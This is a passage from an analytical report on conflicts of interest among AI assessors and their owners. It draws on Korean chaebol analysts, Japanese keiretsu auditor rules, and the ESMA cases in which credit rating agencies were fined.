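The failed deal makes Anthropic's interest less clear. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so it might benefit from a damaging report about OpenAI's models. But it also owns shares in Goodfire and would profit if somebody bought the company at a high price, and OpenAI has been the keenest known buyer. If Anthropic held 2 per cent (an invented figure), a sale at $5 billion would bring it $100 million. Anthropic could therefore gain from Goodfire staying on good terms with OpenAI.

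Goodfire may also do little judging of OpenAI. Its main tasks are to monitor training runs, find faults in them and help with alignment, meaning the effort to make models behave as intended. Its work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. METR, by contrast, is to set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has selected, and look for failures that the company's tests missed. Calling both organisations assessors hides that difference. Goodfire's ownership tie probably poses less of a threat to the independence of a verdict than to confidentiality, because a company partly funded by Anthropic may see how OpenAI trains its models. However, shareholders have no automatic right to a company's client files, and OpenAI can restrict what the embedded researchers take away.

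### One stake, two opposite interests

A developer that invests in an assessor gains an interest in the assessor's verdicts on both itself and its competitors. The table shows which result would benefit the investor or owner in each case. It covers only motives, and assumes that Anthropic has kept its shares and that OpenAI completes its purchase.

| Assessor or tool | Whose model it examines | Investor's or owner's position | Result that would suit the investor or owner |
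|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Meta's | Developer with 49 per cent and no votes | Lenient |
| Scale AI | A competitor's | Competitor with 49 per cent and no votes | Harsh |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI's | Developer with full ownership | Lenient |
| Promptfoo | A competitor's | Competitor with full ownership | Harsh |
| Goodfire | Anthropic's | Developer with a stake of undisclosed size | Lenient |
| Goodfire | OpenAI's | Competitor with a stake of undisclosed size | Unclear |

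Refusing to assess Meta would therefore solve only half of Scale's problem, since Scale could still judge Meta's competitors too harshly. An unfairly harsh verdict on a competitor is at least easier to expose than a lenient one on Meta, because the competitor knows its own model well and has every reason to dispute the result. Nobody with comparable knowledge of Meta's model has the same incentive to challenge an undeserved pass.

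### Investors and donors with a foot on both sides

A shared investor can connect a developer to an assessor even if the developer owns no part of it. Menlo Ventures runs a fund with Anthropic and has a partner on the board of Goodfire, which OpenAI has now given access to its training runs. Menlo announced its links to Anthropic and Goodfire itself. Ownership can be much less visible at the established certification firms, where the relevant shareholder may be a fund whose other holdings few customers would think to look up.

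These firms are likely to get more work. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed an accord with the White House that calls on developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) criticises the accord for not defining independence or explaining how to handle conflicts of interest, and calls for assessors to disclose "relevant commercial relationships" before they start work. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but her description of the accord is accurate. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) also calls for rules for auditors under the accord, and argues that they would protect careful auditors from being undercut. That commentary is tagged with the name of another large certification firm, A-LIGN.

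The term "commercial relationship" could be read to include or exclude an investor's other holdings. Even a small percentage stake in a developer could be worth more to an investor than full ownership of an assessor. Suppose a fund owns all of a certification firm worth $500 million and 0.5 per cent of an AI developer worth $500 billion. Its stake in the developer is worth $2.5 billion, five times as much as the certification firm. If a refused certificate cut the developer's value by 2 per cent, the fund would lose $50 million, a tenth of what the certification firm is worth. This hypothetical example implies nothing about the investors behind Schellman or A-LIGN. It also assumes that one certificate can move a developer's share price, which is hard to believe of a management system certificate but more plausible if a law makes approval a condition of sale.

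Many frontier model evaluators are non-profits, with donors rather than shareholders. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the funding and staff of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that published AEF-1. It describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also give to charities that fund evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity with oil money paid for the inspectors.

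The comparison is fair as far as public trust goes, but it is weaker evidence of influence. A donor cannot appoint a charity's staff the way a parent company appoints a subsidiary's directors, and does not profit from the evaluator's success. The donor's main power is deciding whether to make the next grant, so the relationship is closer to dependence on a client than to common ownership. Some donors may also have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles. Bak-Coleman expects this reply and considers it irrelevant, because the objection is to the structure rather than to anyone's intentions. The map is not exhaustive, and its author made it with extensive help from AI and invites corrections, so individual links are worth checking against the original records.

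### Associations and business groups

Developers and their assessors can also belong to the same organisation without either owning the other. The Coalition for Health AI, a US association whose members included developers, planned a network of assurance laboratories to test medical AI. Members cannot sell the association or draw a profit from it, but members of an association commonly help to choose its leaders and write its criteria. Large developers could therefore shape the tests that they and their smaller competitors must pass.

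A decent argument for including developers and hospitals is that they know how medical models fail, and a panel without them might write tests that are easy to pass and clinically useless. Whether this outweighs the conflict of interest depends on how much say members have over an individual laboratory. If a developer helps to write a general testing method and an unconnected hospital applies it, the developer has little influence over the result. But a hospital that runs a laboratory and also builds models may find itself assessing a competitor's model, or submitting its own to another member that will want favourable treatment in return.

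Large Korean groups come closer to the sister-company case. Samsung, LG and SK all develop AI, and each also has a technically competent IT service company, though this is no evidence that one company certifies another's AI. Much of the testing an IT service company might do for a sister company would be ordinary quality control, such as trying out a chatbot before installing it for a client. This testing would raise the problem of affiliated certification only if the company issued a certificate or a report that outsiders treated as independent.

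In Korea's national foundation model programme, companies build large AI models in consortia, which creates ties that shareholder records would not show. A member that tested its consortium's model would have a stake in the model's success, even if no two members had an owner in common.

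## What happens when firms in a chaebol or keiretsu judge one another?

Companies in a chaebol judge one another when one buys another's shares, or when the group's stockbroker advises investors on the group's other companies. These judgements are about price rather than safety, but they are easier to study than certificates because share prices and reported profits later show who gained and who was wrong.

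### How a family controls companies it barely owns

A family can control many companies cheaply if each company buys a stake in the next. In an invented group of four companies, each company's shares are worth 100 million. The family buys 40 per cent of A, A buys 30 per cent of B, B buys 30 per cent of C, and C buys 30 per cent of D. The other shareholders are small and rarely vote together, so the largest holder chooses the directors of each company.

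The family's cash-flow share in D is the product of the stakes along the chain: 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0108, or about 1 per cent.

| Company | Largest shareholder | Votes the family commands | Family's cash-flow share | Control–ownership gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The family | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| B | A | 30% | 12% | 18 points |
| C | B | 30% | 3.6% | 26.4 points |
| D | C | 30% | 1.08% | 28.9 points |

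The last column shows the family's share of votes minus its share of cash flow. This measure is common in research on chaebols, including Kim, Lim and Sung's mid-2000s working paper *What Determines the Ownership Structure of Business Conglomerates*. The family has invested 40 million and outside investors 270 million, yet the family runs all four companies.

Cross-shareholdings can strengthen this control at no cost to the family. If D spends 15 million on shares in A, the family controls 55 per cent of A's votes, although nearly all of that money belonged to other people. Kim, Lee and Park describe pyramids and cross-shareholdings as common in business groups, and note that earlier research mainly attributes the lower value of group firms to the resulting gap between control and ownership.

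The family's incentives depend on where the assessor sits in the chain. If A were an AI laboratory and D its certifier, the family would receive 40 of every 100 million that the laboratory gained and bear about 1 of every 100 million that the certifier lost. This is a more extreme version of the case in the incentive model where the owner holds a tenth of the assessor. If the two companies swapped places, the family would have far more to lose from a scandal at the certifier than to gain from a successful launch, and it might insist on strict tests. A rule that treated all sister companies alike would ignore this difference in incentives.

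### Do families move money between their companies?

If D pays A 20 million for a building worth 10 million, the family gains 4 million through A and loses about 0.1 million through D, while D's small shareholders lose 7 million. This is called tunnelling, and it can also take the form of cheap loans, overpriced supplies or the rescue of a failing sister company.

In *Tunneling or Value Added*, Bae, Kang and Kim (2002) looked for tunneling in acquisitions by chaebol companies, using a sample of 107 mergers and 87 firms between 1981 and 1997. On average, the buyer's share price fell and its minority shareholders lost money, but the controlling shareholder gained because the purchase raised the value of other companies in the group. Khanna and Yafeh (2015) report in *Business Groups in Emerging Markets*, a survey first published in 2007, that the companies bought were often in poor financial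 health.

Private share offerings allow a sharper test, because the two companies have to agree on a price. Baek, Kang and Lee (2006), in *Business Groups and Tunneling*, studied cases in which a chaebol company sold shares, or securities linked to shares, directly to chosen buyers. They focused on sales where a sister company paid a premium and the controlling shareholder stood to gain overall from its stakes in the two companies. The seller's share-price return when the sale was announced was 8.8 per cent higher than that of other sellers, and the buyer's was 5.8 per cent lower than that of other buyers. Investors apparently understood that the buyer was overpaying.

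Money could also flow the other way. Baek, Kang and Lee (2004), an earlier version of the paper that covers offerings from 1989 to 2000, reports that chaebol companies with good past results tended to sell securities cheaply to other members, which benefited the buyers at the sellers' expense. In both versions, the price in sales between sister companies is a poor guide to what the securities were worth.

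Khanna and Yafeh point out that what looks like tunnelling may sometimes be a form of insurance, in which strong members help weak ones and expect the same help later. South Korea is one of the few countries where they found clear signs of such risk sharing. In their data on 427 Korean firms from 1991 to 1995, the 218 group firms had a median return on assets of 4.8 per cent, slightly below the 5.1 per cent of the others, but their returns varied less from year to year.

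Weak companies may also be weak for reasons other than tunnelling. Almeida, Park and colleagues argue that families may place less profitable firms in pyramids to begin with, which would explain those firms' poor results. Khanna and Yafeh summarise a study of 419 chaebol companies from 1986 to 1996, which found that performance shaped ownership rather than the reverse. But the study also reported that owners used internal trade to move profits between companies.

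A change in Korean law provides better evidence, because companies did not choose it. A 1999 reform made the boards of firms with assets above 2 trillion won more independent relative to those of smaller firms. Black, Jang and colleagues (2015) treat it as a natural experiment and conclude that less tunnelling can be an important reason why better governance raises a company's value. This suggests that tunnelling was taking place before the reform. It also seems to have continued afterwards. Cho and Lim (2018), in *Tunneling by Related-party Transactions*, found a statistically significant link between controlling shareholders' cash-flow rights and their earnings, which they interpret as a transfer of wealth through trade between group companies.

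Economists need to know whether a transfer was tunnelling or insurance to judge its effect on minority shareholders, but the distinction matters less for certification. A certifier that passes a faulty model misleads the model's users just as badly whether it does so to help a sister company through a bad year or to enrich the family. A false pass also leaves less evidence than an overpriced building, because there is no invoice to compare with a market price.

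### Analysts who rate their own group

Securities analysts resemble affiliated assessors more closely than companies that trade with each other do. They study companies for brokerages and publish their opinions for investors, who cannot do the same work themselves. They forecast earnings per share, set a target price for the stock and recommend buying, holding or selling. Some chaebols have large stakes in securities firms whose analysts cover other companies in the group, so a Korean investor may read a report on a carmaker by an analyst at a brokerage in the same group.

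*Chaebol-affiliated analysts* (Song, Mantecon and Altintig, 2012) uses forecasts, recommendations and target prices from 2000 to 2008 to compare analysts who covered companies in their own chaebol with analysts at independent brokerages and at the brokerages of other chaebols. The analysts at other chaebols' brokerages are a useful comparison because they also work for a large family group but have no tie to the company they are judging.

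Affiliated analysts were more optimistic on all three measures. Their earnings forecasts missed by an average of 5.36 per cent, compared with 3.23 per cent for other analysts. Their recommendations were almost one level more favourable, nearly enough to turn a "hold" into a "buy", and their target prices were 2.5 per cent higher. The gaps in recommendations and target prices remained after Song and colleagues controlled for differences between companies and between analysts.

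The result for earnings is the most worrying of the three. The analysts were generous in their earnings forecasts as well as their recommendations, even though anyone can compare a forecast with the company's accounts within about a year. A generous recommendation would have been a safer way to please the group, because it is vaguer and its author can defend it long after the share price has fallen. The prospect of later checks may have restrained the analysts, but it didn't remove the bias.

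News Corp's film critics, by contrast, showed no detectable favouritism towards their sister studio, perhaps because a single review matters less to a studio than a good rating does to a company about to sell shares. Korea's regulator can assign outside auditors to some companies, but brokerages choose their own analysts.

A brokerage can also favour its own group while appearing strict overall. In a dissertation on recommendations for companies on the Korean Stock Exchange, Jung found that chaebol brokerages were less favourable than unaffiliated ones overall but more favourable towards companies in their own chaebol. A certifier's total failure rate could mislead in the same way. Suppose it fails 40 per cent of outside developers' systems and 10 per cent of its own group's, and the group accounts for a tenth of its work. Its overall failure rate would be 37 per cent, which looks strict.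 The difference is visible only if the certifier reports its own group's results separately, and even then the group's systems might simply be better.

Affiliated analysts may also do less to discipline managers. *Cost stickiness* is the tendency of a company's costs to fall less when sales drop than they rise when sales grow. This can happen when managers are slow to cut staff they no longer need, and scrutiny by analysts could push them to act sooner. *Analyst Coverage, Group Affiliation, and Cost Stickiness* reports that greater coverage by analysts from a company's own group was associated with stickier costs, especially under a powerful chief executive. The paper concludes that monitoring within the group was ineffective. If AI certifiers behaved the same way, some laboratories would pass undeservedly, and those expecting an easy inspection would have less reason to fix faults beforehand.

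### Did investors see through the bias?

A biased report does less damage if its readers know about the bias and allow for it. Song and colleagues found that share prices reacted no differently to recommendations from affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, and concluded that investors had not recognised the conflict of interest.

Lim and Kim (2019), in *Market reaction to optimistic bias in the recommendations of chaebol-affiliated analysts*, came to a different conclusion. Share prices, trading volume and the responses of independent analysts all suggested that the market initially discounted "buy" recommendations from affiliated analysts. Jung, by contrast, found that share prices responded more strongly when a brokerage rated a company in its own chaebol.

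These results can be partly reconciled, because an affiliated analyst may be biased and also know more than an outsider. A sensible investor would then discount the recommendation for bias but give it more weight for knowledge. If the two adjustments cancelled out, prices would react as they do to an outsider's report, and Song and colleagues' result would not prove that investors were naive. Differences in period and method could also explain some of the disagreement. The evidence that affiliated analysts favour their group is considerably stronger than the evidence on whether readers correct for it.

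Investors are also unusually well placed to correct for the bias. They have money at stake, can read several analysts on the same company and can change their minds the next day. A hospital that sees one certificate for a diagnostic system has none of these advantages. Professional investors may have missed the bias even with years of published forecasts, so a disclosure line on an AI certificate seems unlikely to be enough.

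### Ties without an owner

A keiretsu has no controlling family, so its influence on a verdict would have to work differently. Suppose that ten companies each own 3 per cent of each of the other nine. Together, the other members then hold 27 per cent of each company's shares, which is enough to make a hostile takeover difficult, but no single member can appoint another's board. If one of the ten were a certifier and another an AI developer, a gain of 100 million at the developer would be worth only 3 million to the certifier as a shareholder. Future orders from other members might matter more to it.

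A company's main bank is the lender it relies on most. In the usual account, the bank also owns some of the company's shares, watches its management and steps in when the company gets into trouble. Murphy, who dealt with Sumitomo Bank while working for the American bank Chase, recalls that Sumitomo regularly lent staff to Asahi, the group's struggling brewer, and that two of Asahi's presidents came from the bank. That kind of influence would not appear in a shareholder register.

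A lender's interest in a safety verdict differs from an owner's. Suppose, with invented figures, that a main bank holds 5 per cent of an AI developer and has lent it 200 million. A false pass would add 100 million to the developer's value, of which the bank would receive 5 million. But the false pass has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered, which would bankrupt the developer and cost the bank half its loan. The bank's expected loss of 20 million (0.2 × 100 million) exceeds its gain, so it prefers an honest fail. If the fail itself would bankrupt the developer, however, the bank would be certain to lose 100 million, so it would prefer the false pass. A bank with influence over a certifier might therefore push for caution while the developer is healthy and for leniency once it is in trouble.

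### Japan's definition of an outsider

Japanese law had to decide whether directors and company auditors who come from a parent or sister company count as outsiders. A company auditor (*kansayaku*) is an officer whom shareholders elect to check the directors' work, and is distinct from the accounting firm that audits the books. A company with a board of company auditors needs at least three of them, and at least half must be outsiders. Many companies found these outsiders at their parent company or main bank.

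Before the reform, only a candidate's ties to the company and its subsidiaries counted under the Companies Act, so a manager at the parent could supervise the subsidiary's directors as an "outside" auditor while still drawing a salary from the parent. Japan's parliament changed the definition in June 2014, with effect from May 2015. The table shows how the new definition applies to several candidates, assuming they have no other ties to the company.

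| Candidate for outside company auditor | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Serving manager of the parent company | Outsider | Not an outsider |
| Serving manager of a sister company | Outsider | Not an outsider |
| Non-executive director of a sister company | Outsider | Outsider |
| Manager who left the parent last month | Outsider | Outsider |
| Spouse of one of the company's directors | Outsider | Not an outsider |
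| Employee who left the company itself 12 years ago | Not an outsider | Outsider |
| Serving manager of the main bank | Outsider | Outsider |

The reform closed the most obvious gap by treating a person who controls the company like a parent company. The founder of a family group therefore can't serve as an outsider, and neither can managers of other companies the founder controls. A certification rule in the same terms would bar a certifier's managers from acting as outsiders at a laboratory with the same parent.

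But the new definition is looser for former employees of the company, who used to be barred for life and are now generally barred for ten years. People from a parent or sister company face no waiting period, because their eligibility under the Act depends only on the post they hold now. A parent could have a manager resign one day and propose the same person as an outside auditor the next. The former manager might remain loyal to the parent or hope to return.

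The Act also leaves out companies with small cross-shareholdings and the main bank, unless the bank controls the company. Its wording therefore fits a Korean family group better than the groups Japan is known for. The Tokyo Stock Exchange's separate test for "independent" directors and auditors of listed companies goes further and can rule out executives of a major business partner, which may include a main bank. An auditor can therefore be an outsider in law but not independent under the exchange's rules.

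### Were the keiretsu ever real groups?

In *The Fable of the Keiretsu* (2002), the economist Yoshiro Miwa and the legal scholar Mark Ramseyer argue that this whole picture of Japanese business is wrong. They think the groups never had any economic substance, and that cross-shareholdings were "trivial" even when the ties were supposedly strongest. Economists had put keiretsu membership into many statistical models, but the results changed haphazardly with the list of members they used. The few stable results came from the way the lists selected companies.

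Most scholars took their lists of keiretsu members from *Research on the Keiretsu*, an annual directory that a little-known Marxist research institute had published since 1960. According to *The Fable of the Keiretsu* (2000), an earlier paper in Japanese, the institute claimed to group companies by function but sorted them by their largest lender. Two companies could thus be listed in the same group because they had the same largest lender, even if they had never dealt with each other.

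In *The Fable of the Keiretsu, and Other Tales of Japan*, Miwa and Ramseyer (2004) also deny that Japan ever had a main bank system or has too few outside directors. They argue that companies competing for customers and capital survive only if their governance suits their markets. On this view, the 2014 reform had little to fix.

The criticism of the directory is persuasive, but the conclusion that keiretsu never existed goes too far. Puchniak objects in *A Skeptic's Guide to Miwa and Ramseyer's "The Fable of the Keiretsu"* that a thing can exist even if a description of it is flawed. Murphy's story about Asahi is a single anecdote, but it also counts against the conclusion, because a bank that supplies a brewer with two presidents has a closer relationship with it than a list of lenders would suggest.

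There is also statistical evidence on the other side. *Inter-firm Relationships and Leverage Adjustment* (2013) measured ties between Japanese companies by membership of an industrial group, membership of a presidents' council (a club for the heads of group companies) and cross-shareholding. Closely tied companies carried more debt, which fits the idea that they could count on help in a crisis. Miwa and Ramseyer's objection to the lists applies to the first measure but much less to cross-shareholding, which can be measured without deciding which companies form a group. However, the result concerns borrowing and does not show that members judged one another's products or accounts more kindly.

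The dispute suggests that a shared group name, or a place on a published list of members, is weak evidence of influence. A certifier and a developer might both be listed under "Sumitomo" and have almost nothing to do with each other. Two unlisted companies might share a lender, exchange staff and depend on each other's orders. An accreditation body deciding whether an assessor is independent would learn more by asking directly about loans, staff exchanges and orders.

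### The case for groups where markets are weak

Khanna and Yafeh found in their survey that business groups can sometimes make up for institutions that a country lacks, though they do not regard groups as either good or bad in general. A group can finance new companies from its own profits when banks know little about them. It can also train workers when skilled ones are scarce, as Hyundai did by setting up a centre for technical staff across the group. A new company can also use the group's name, which customers and lenders already know.

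In at least one case, membership of a group partly served as a certificate. In the early twentieth century, British investors put money into overseas companies tied to family-run merchant houses. They apparently saw the tie as a "stamp of certification" rather than a reason to fear that the family would cheat them. The houses had a reputation to protect, and investors had few other ways to judge a distant rubber or trading company.

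AI assessment is an underdeveloped market in much the same sense. Trained testers are scarce, and there is no accreditation programme specific to frontier AI auditors. A large group might train testers faster than an independent start-up could, and pay for equipment that a small firm couldn't afford. Khanna and Yafeh's argument therefore gives some support for allowing affiliated assessors in the early years. They also cite evidence that the advantages of groups can fade as markets develop. Chaebol companies, for example, traded at a premium on the stock market until the early 1990s and at a discount from about 1994. So an exemption for affiliated assessors could reasonably have an end date.

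Investors who relied on a merchant house's name would lose money if its judgment was poor, and they could refuse to invest again. A group that certifies its own AI may lack this check, since its customers may stay happy while the harm falls on people who never bought anything from it, such as job applicants whom a biased system rejects.

### From share prices to safety verdicts

Song and colleagues could measure favouritism because analysts make many forecasts, several analysts cover the same company, and the forecasts can later be checked against accounts and share prices. Safety verdicts rarely meet these conditions. A fail may keep an AI system off the market, in which case nobody learns whether it was dangerous. A pass can look correct for years if a serious fault appears only in unusual circumstances.

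A similar study of certifiers would need a lot of data. Suppose that 2 per cent of the systems passed by unaffiliated certifiers cause a serious incident within a year, and that leniency raises the figure to 4 per cent for affiliated certifiers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher would have to follow about 1,140 systems from each kind of certifier. There are far too few frontier models for that, although there might eventually be enough common products such as recruitment software. This rough calculation assumes that both kinds of certifier see equally risky systems and that every incident becomes known.

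Some AI assessments are easier to check than this suggests. If an affiliated assessor reports a model's score on a benchmark, an outsider with access to the same model and questions can rerun the test the same week. Several assessors could also examine one model independently, so that their findings could be compared as the Korean analysts' were. Such checks work better for measurable abilities than for judgements such as whether a laboratory's safeguards are adequate, on which honest assessors may disagree.

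Unlike analysts' ratings, certificates are also pass or fail. An investor who distrusts a "buy" from an affiliated analyst can buy fewer shares or wait for another opinion. When a law requires a certificate for sale, a system that barely passed with a friendly assessor can be sold on the same terms as one that passed easily with a strict assessor.

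## What happened when credit rating agencies rated companies their own shareholders held?

A credit rating is a grade that gives an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's scale starts at Aaa and goes down in steps called notches, to Aa1, Aa2 and so on. Rating agencies resemble certifiers more closely than Korea's stock analysts do. Investors rely on both ratings and analysts' reports, but ratings also have legal consequences. Banks and insurers, for example, need less capital to hold highly rated bonds. The line between investment grade and the speculative grades below it works much like a pass mark. But a rating is easier to check than most certificates, because two or three agencies often grade the same bond.

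Since around 1970, the agencies have mainly charged the borrowers they rate, and most research on their conflicts of interest is about these fees. Fees could make an agency lenient towards every borrower, whereas a shareholder's influence should show up as favours for the companies that shareholder has invested in.

### Who owned the agencies?

Moody's became part of the business information company Dun & Bradstreet in 1962. Standard & Poor's (S&P) belonged to the publisher McGraw-Hill. Fitch merged in 1997 with IBCA, a subsidiary of the French holding company Fimalac. The American publisher Hearst bought 20 per cent of Fitch in 2006, raised its stake to half in 2012, and now owns the agency after buying Fimalac's stakes, according to Reuters' *EU watchdog fines Fitch 5.13 million euros* (2019).

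A bank or investment company that owns a rating agency may have money in the companies the agency rates, whereas a publisher that owns one has little reason to care about the ratings. In 1984 Security Pacific Bank proposed to buy Duff and Phelps, then the fourth largest agency. The Federal Reserve Board discouraged the deal, ruling that Duff and Phelps would have to stop issuing public ratings because the bank would in effect be rating its own borrowers.

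Moody's gained shareholders that also held companies it rated when Dun & Bradstreet spun it off and its shares began trading in New York on 4 October 2000. From 2001 to 2010 its largest shareholders were Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, with an average of 16.4 per cent, and the fund manager Davis Selected Advisors, with 6.9 per cent. Neither controlled Moody's, so the case tests whether a minority stake is enough to affect an assessor's judgement.

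### Did Moody's favour its shareholders' companies?

*Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) found that Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P and Fitch did to bonds from companies that mattered to these two shareholders. The figures here come from an earlier draft, *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015), which covers 9,550 bonds that 972 companies issued between 2001 and 2010.

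Kedia and colleagues compared the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave each bond. They converted the ratings to numbers, with 1 for the best, and subtracted Moody's number from S&P's. If S&P gives a bond an 8 and Moody's gives it a 7, the difference is 1, which means Moody's was one notch more generous. A recession or a weak balance sheet should affect both ratings, so its effect should largely cancel out.

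They then compared this difference for two sets of bonds. The first set contained 927 bonds from companies that were important to a large, long-term shareholder of Moody's, and the second contained the rest. The shareholder had to have owned at least 5 per cent of Moody's for 12 quarters in a row, which only Berkshire and Davis had done. The company had to have made up at least 0.25 per cent of that shareholder's portfolio for a year.

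With company and bond features such as size, debt and maturity held constant, Moody's rated the first set 0.467 notches more generously. That is equivalent to giving nearly half of these bonds one extra notch and rating the rest normally. The gap varied with the strength of the tie.

| Bonds from | Moody's extra generosity, in notches |
|---|---|
| Davis's important companies | 0.45 |
| Berkshire's important companies | 0.588 |
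| The tenth of important companies in which the two shareholders owned the largest stakes | 0.73 |
| The tenth that they had held longest | 0.74 |
| Important companies of large shareholders who did not stay | No significant difference |

Moody's was also slower to downgrade companies that were important to Berkshire or Davis. When both agencies eventually made the same downgrade, Moody's timing relative to S&P's was about 71 days later for these companies than for others. There was no significant difference for upgrades, but only five of the 168 matching upgrades involved these companies.

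Each extra notch in a Moody's rating was associated with a yield 0.26 percentage points lower. For the average bond issue of $325 million, the gap of 0.467 notches was therefore worth about $400,000 a year in interest. Investors accepted the lower yield whether or not the borrower was tied to Moody's shareholders, so they do not seem to have discounted these ratings for the conflict of interest.

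### Could something else explain the gap?

Kedia and colleagues tested whether Berkshire and Davis had simply picked sound companies whose quality Moody's recognised sooner than S&P did. They looked at the same companies' bonds before Moody's went public and found that Moody's had not favoured them then, even when Berkshire or Davis already had large investments in them. Moody's favoured them only after the two investors became its shareholders.

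Leniency by Moody's seems to explain the gap better than harshness by S&P. Moody's graded these companies more softly than comparable ones, while S&P graded them no more harshly. The gap also remained in a comparison of Moody's with Fitch.

A third possibility is that a shared shareholder gave Moody's better information. If so, its higher grades should have gone with a lower risk of default, and its rating changes should have moved the price of insurance against default more than usual. Kedia and colleagues found neither effect, but this is the weakest of their tests. Around 34 of some 850 Moody's rating changes in the insurance data (about 4 per cent) involved the companies in question, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Actual defaults couldn't answer the question either, because none of the 927 bonds defaulted within two years of issue.

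Fees are the hardest explanation to rule out. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that Moody's became more generous to borrowers after it went public, especially to clients that posed a greater conflict of interest. Berkshire's favourite companies may also have been valuable clients. Comparing ratings before and after 2000 can't fully separate the two influences, because the new shareholders and the new pressure for revenue arrived together. The ownership study adjusts for a company's size but not for the fees it paid. Still, fees alone would not obviously explain why the gap grew with the shareholders' stakes, or why companies held by short-term shareholders weren't favoured.

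The study also covers only one agency and two investors. S&P provides a limited second test, because Goldman Sachs was the only investor that met the definition of a large, long-term shareholder of McGraw-Hill, and it did so for just three quarters. The 2015 draft reported significant favouritism towards companies in which Goldman had invested, but the published abstract calls the evidence on S&P "weak". The preprint *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls* uses a different method, estimating how Moody's would have rated Berkshire's companies without the flotation. It also finds persistent inflation, but it adds no new agency or owner.

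Moody's rejects the conclusion and told the Financial Times that share ownership has "absolutely no bearing" on its ratings. In April 2009, it cut the rating of Berkshire, its largest shareholder, by two notches, from Aaa to Aa2 (McIntyre 2009, *Buffett & Berkshire*). The downgrade is good evidence that Moody's was willing to offend Berkshire in public, but weaker evidence against an average bias of half a notch across hundreds of bonds from less conspicuous companies.

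Berkshire is unlikely to have directly ordered better ratings, because it probably had little to gain. If it owned a tenth of a borrower that saved $400,000 a year, its share of the saving would be $40,000, too little to justify risking the agency's reputation. The gain could be larger, since a better rating can have other benefits, such as a higher share price, and a company may have many bonds. Kedia and colleagues offer no evidence of an order. They point out that Berkshire's and Davis's large holdings were public knowledge, and that a borrower had good reason to mention its famous investor when it met the agency. Staff at Moody's could have tried to please the shareholders without being asked.

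### Fitch and its French shareholder

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises rating agencies in the EU, has twice fined Fitch over its dealings with its French owners. In the first case, ESMA (2016) found that senior Fitch analysts had told senior people at Fimalac, one of those owners, about rating decisions on governments before the decisions were public. They did so in nine email exchanges between December 2010 and June 2012, about six countries including Greece, Italy and Spain. The leak accounted for €495,000 of a €1.38 million fine, which also covered Fitch's failure to give Slovenia enough time to respond to a downgrade. ESMA did not accuse Fimalac of changing a rating, but analysts know that an owner who hears of a decision in advance has a chance to object.

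In the second case, one man indirectly owned 20 per cent of Fitch through a French company between June 2013 and April 2018 while sitting on the boards of organisations that Fitch rated. ESMA did not name him, but GlobalCapital's *Fitch fined over de Lacharrière conflict of interest* identifies him as the French billionaire Marc Ladreit de Lacharrière. Since June 2013, EU law had prohibited an agency from issuing a new rating in this situation. ESMA fined Fitch a total of €5,132,500, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA fines Fitch €5,132,500 for breaches of conflict of interest requirements* (2019). The breaches below are from ESMA's *Public Notice* (2019).

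| Subject of the breach | What Fitch did | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Renault, the carmaker | Issued eight new ratings while he was a director | €1,125,000 |
| Casino, a French retailer | Issued four new ratings while he was a director | €1,050,000 |
| FNSP, a French political science foundation | Kept an existing rating without disclosing his board seat, or considering whether to change or withdraw the rating, until January 2016 | €1,307,500 |
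| Fitch's own organisation | Had inadequate procedures and internal controls | €1,650,000 |

The breaches arose from the shareholder's board seats, so ESMA did not need to show that he owned any part of the three organisations. His stake in Fitch gave him possible influence over the rating of Renault, a company he had a duty to as a board member.

Fitch mainly argued that it had issued nothing new. It had rated Renault since 1999, before the shareholder joined the board, and the eight disputed ratings applied to particular bonds and followed from the old rating of the company. ESMA replied that the law does not distinguish between rating a company and rating its bonds. Fitch also argued that FNSP's board lacked the powers of a normal company board. ESMA rejected this too, noting that the board dealt with budgets, acquisitions and investments.

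Fitch disclosed the Renault board seat in most of its announcements about the company, but left it out of one about an upgrade in November 2014 and corrected the omission two months later. ESMA treated that omission as a breach but did not find negligence, so it imposed no fine for it.

None of this established that a rating was wrong. Under EU law, proof that a breach had damaged the quality of ratings would have increased the fine. In ESMA's *Decision of the Board of Supervisors* (2019) on Renault, the increase would have been €312,500, half the basic amount of €625,000. ESMA did not apply it, explaining that this would require comparing the ratings Fitch issued with those it would have issued without the breach, which was "very difficult" when the breach was issuing any rating at all.

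Fitch's own credit officer reviewed the Renault ratings and concluded that they were sound. All three big agencies had downgraded Renault at similar times and rated it at the equivalent of BBB-, the lowest investment grade. Fitch had an interest in the result of the review, but the comparison with Moody's and S&P is easy to check and counts in Fitch's favour. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Fitch also said that no breach had affected the outcome of a rating and that it had interpreted the rules in good faith.

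The shareholder decided to stay on Renault's board, so Fitch withdrew its ratings of the Renault securities issued since June 2013. Investors lost Fitch's opinion of those securities, though nobody had shown it to be biased.

### Moody's and the missing disclosures

Two years later, ESMA (2021) fined five Moody's companies a total of €3,703,000. The case was mostly about poor record-keeping. An agency must tell the public when one of its larger shareholders has a sizeable stake in a company it rates, or a seat on that company's board. Between 2013 and 2017, Moody's failed to make these disclosures properly 278 times, for 101 rated organisations.

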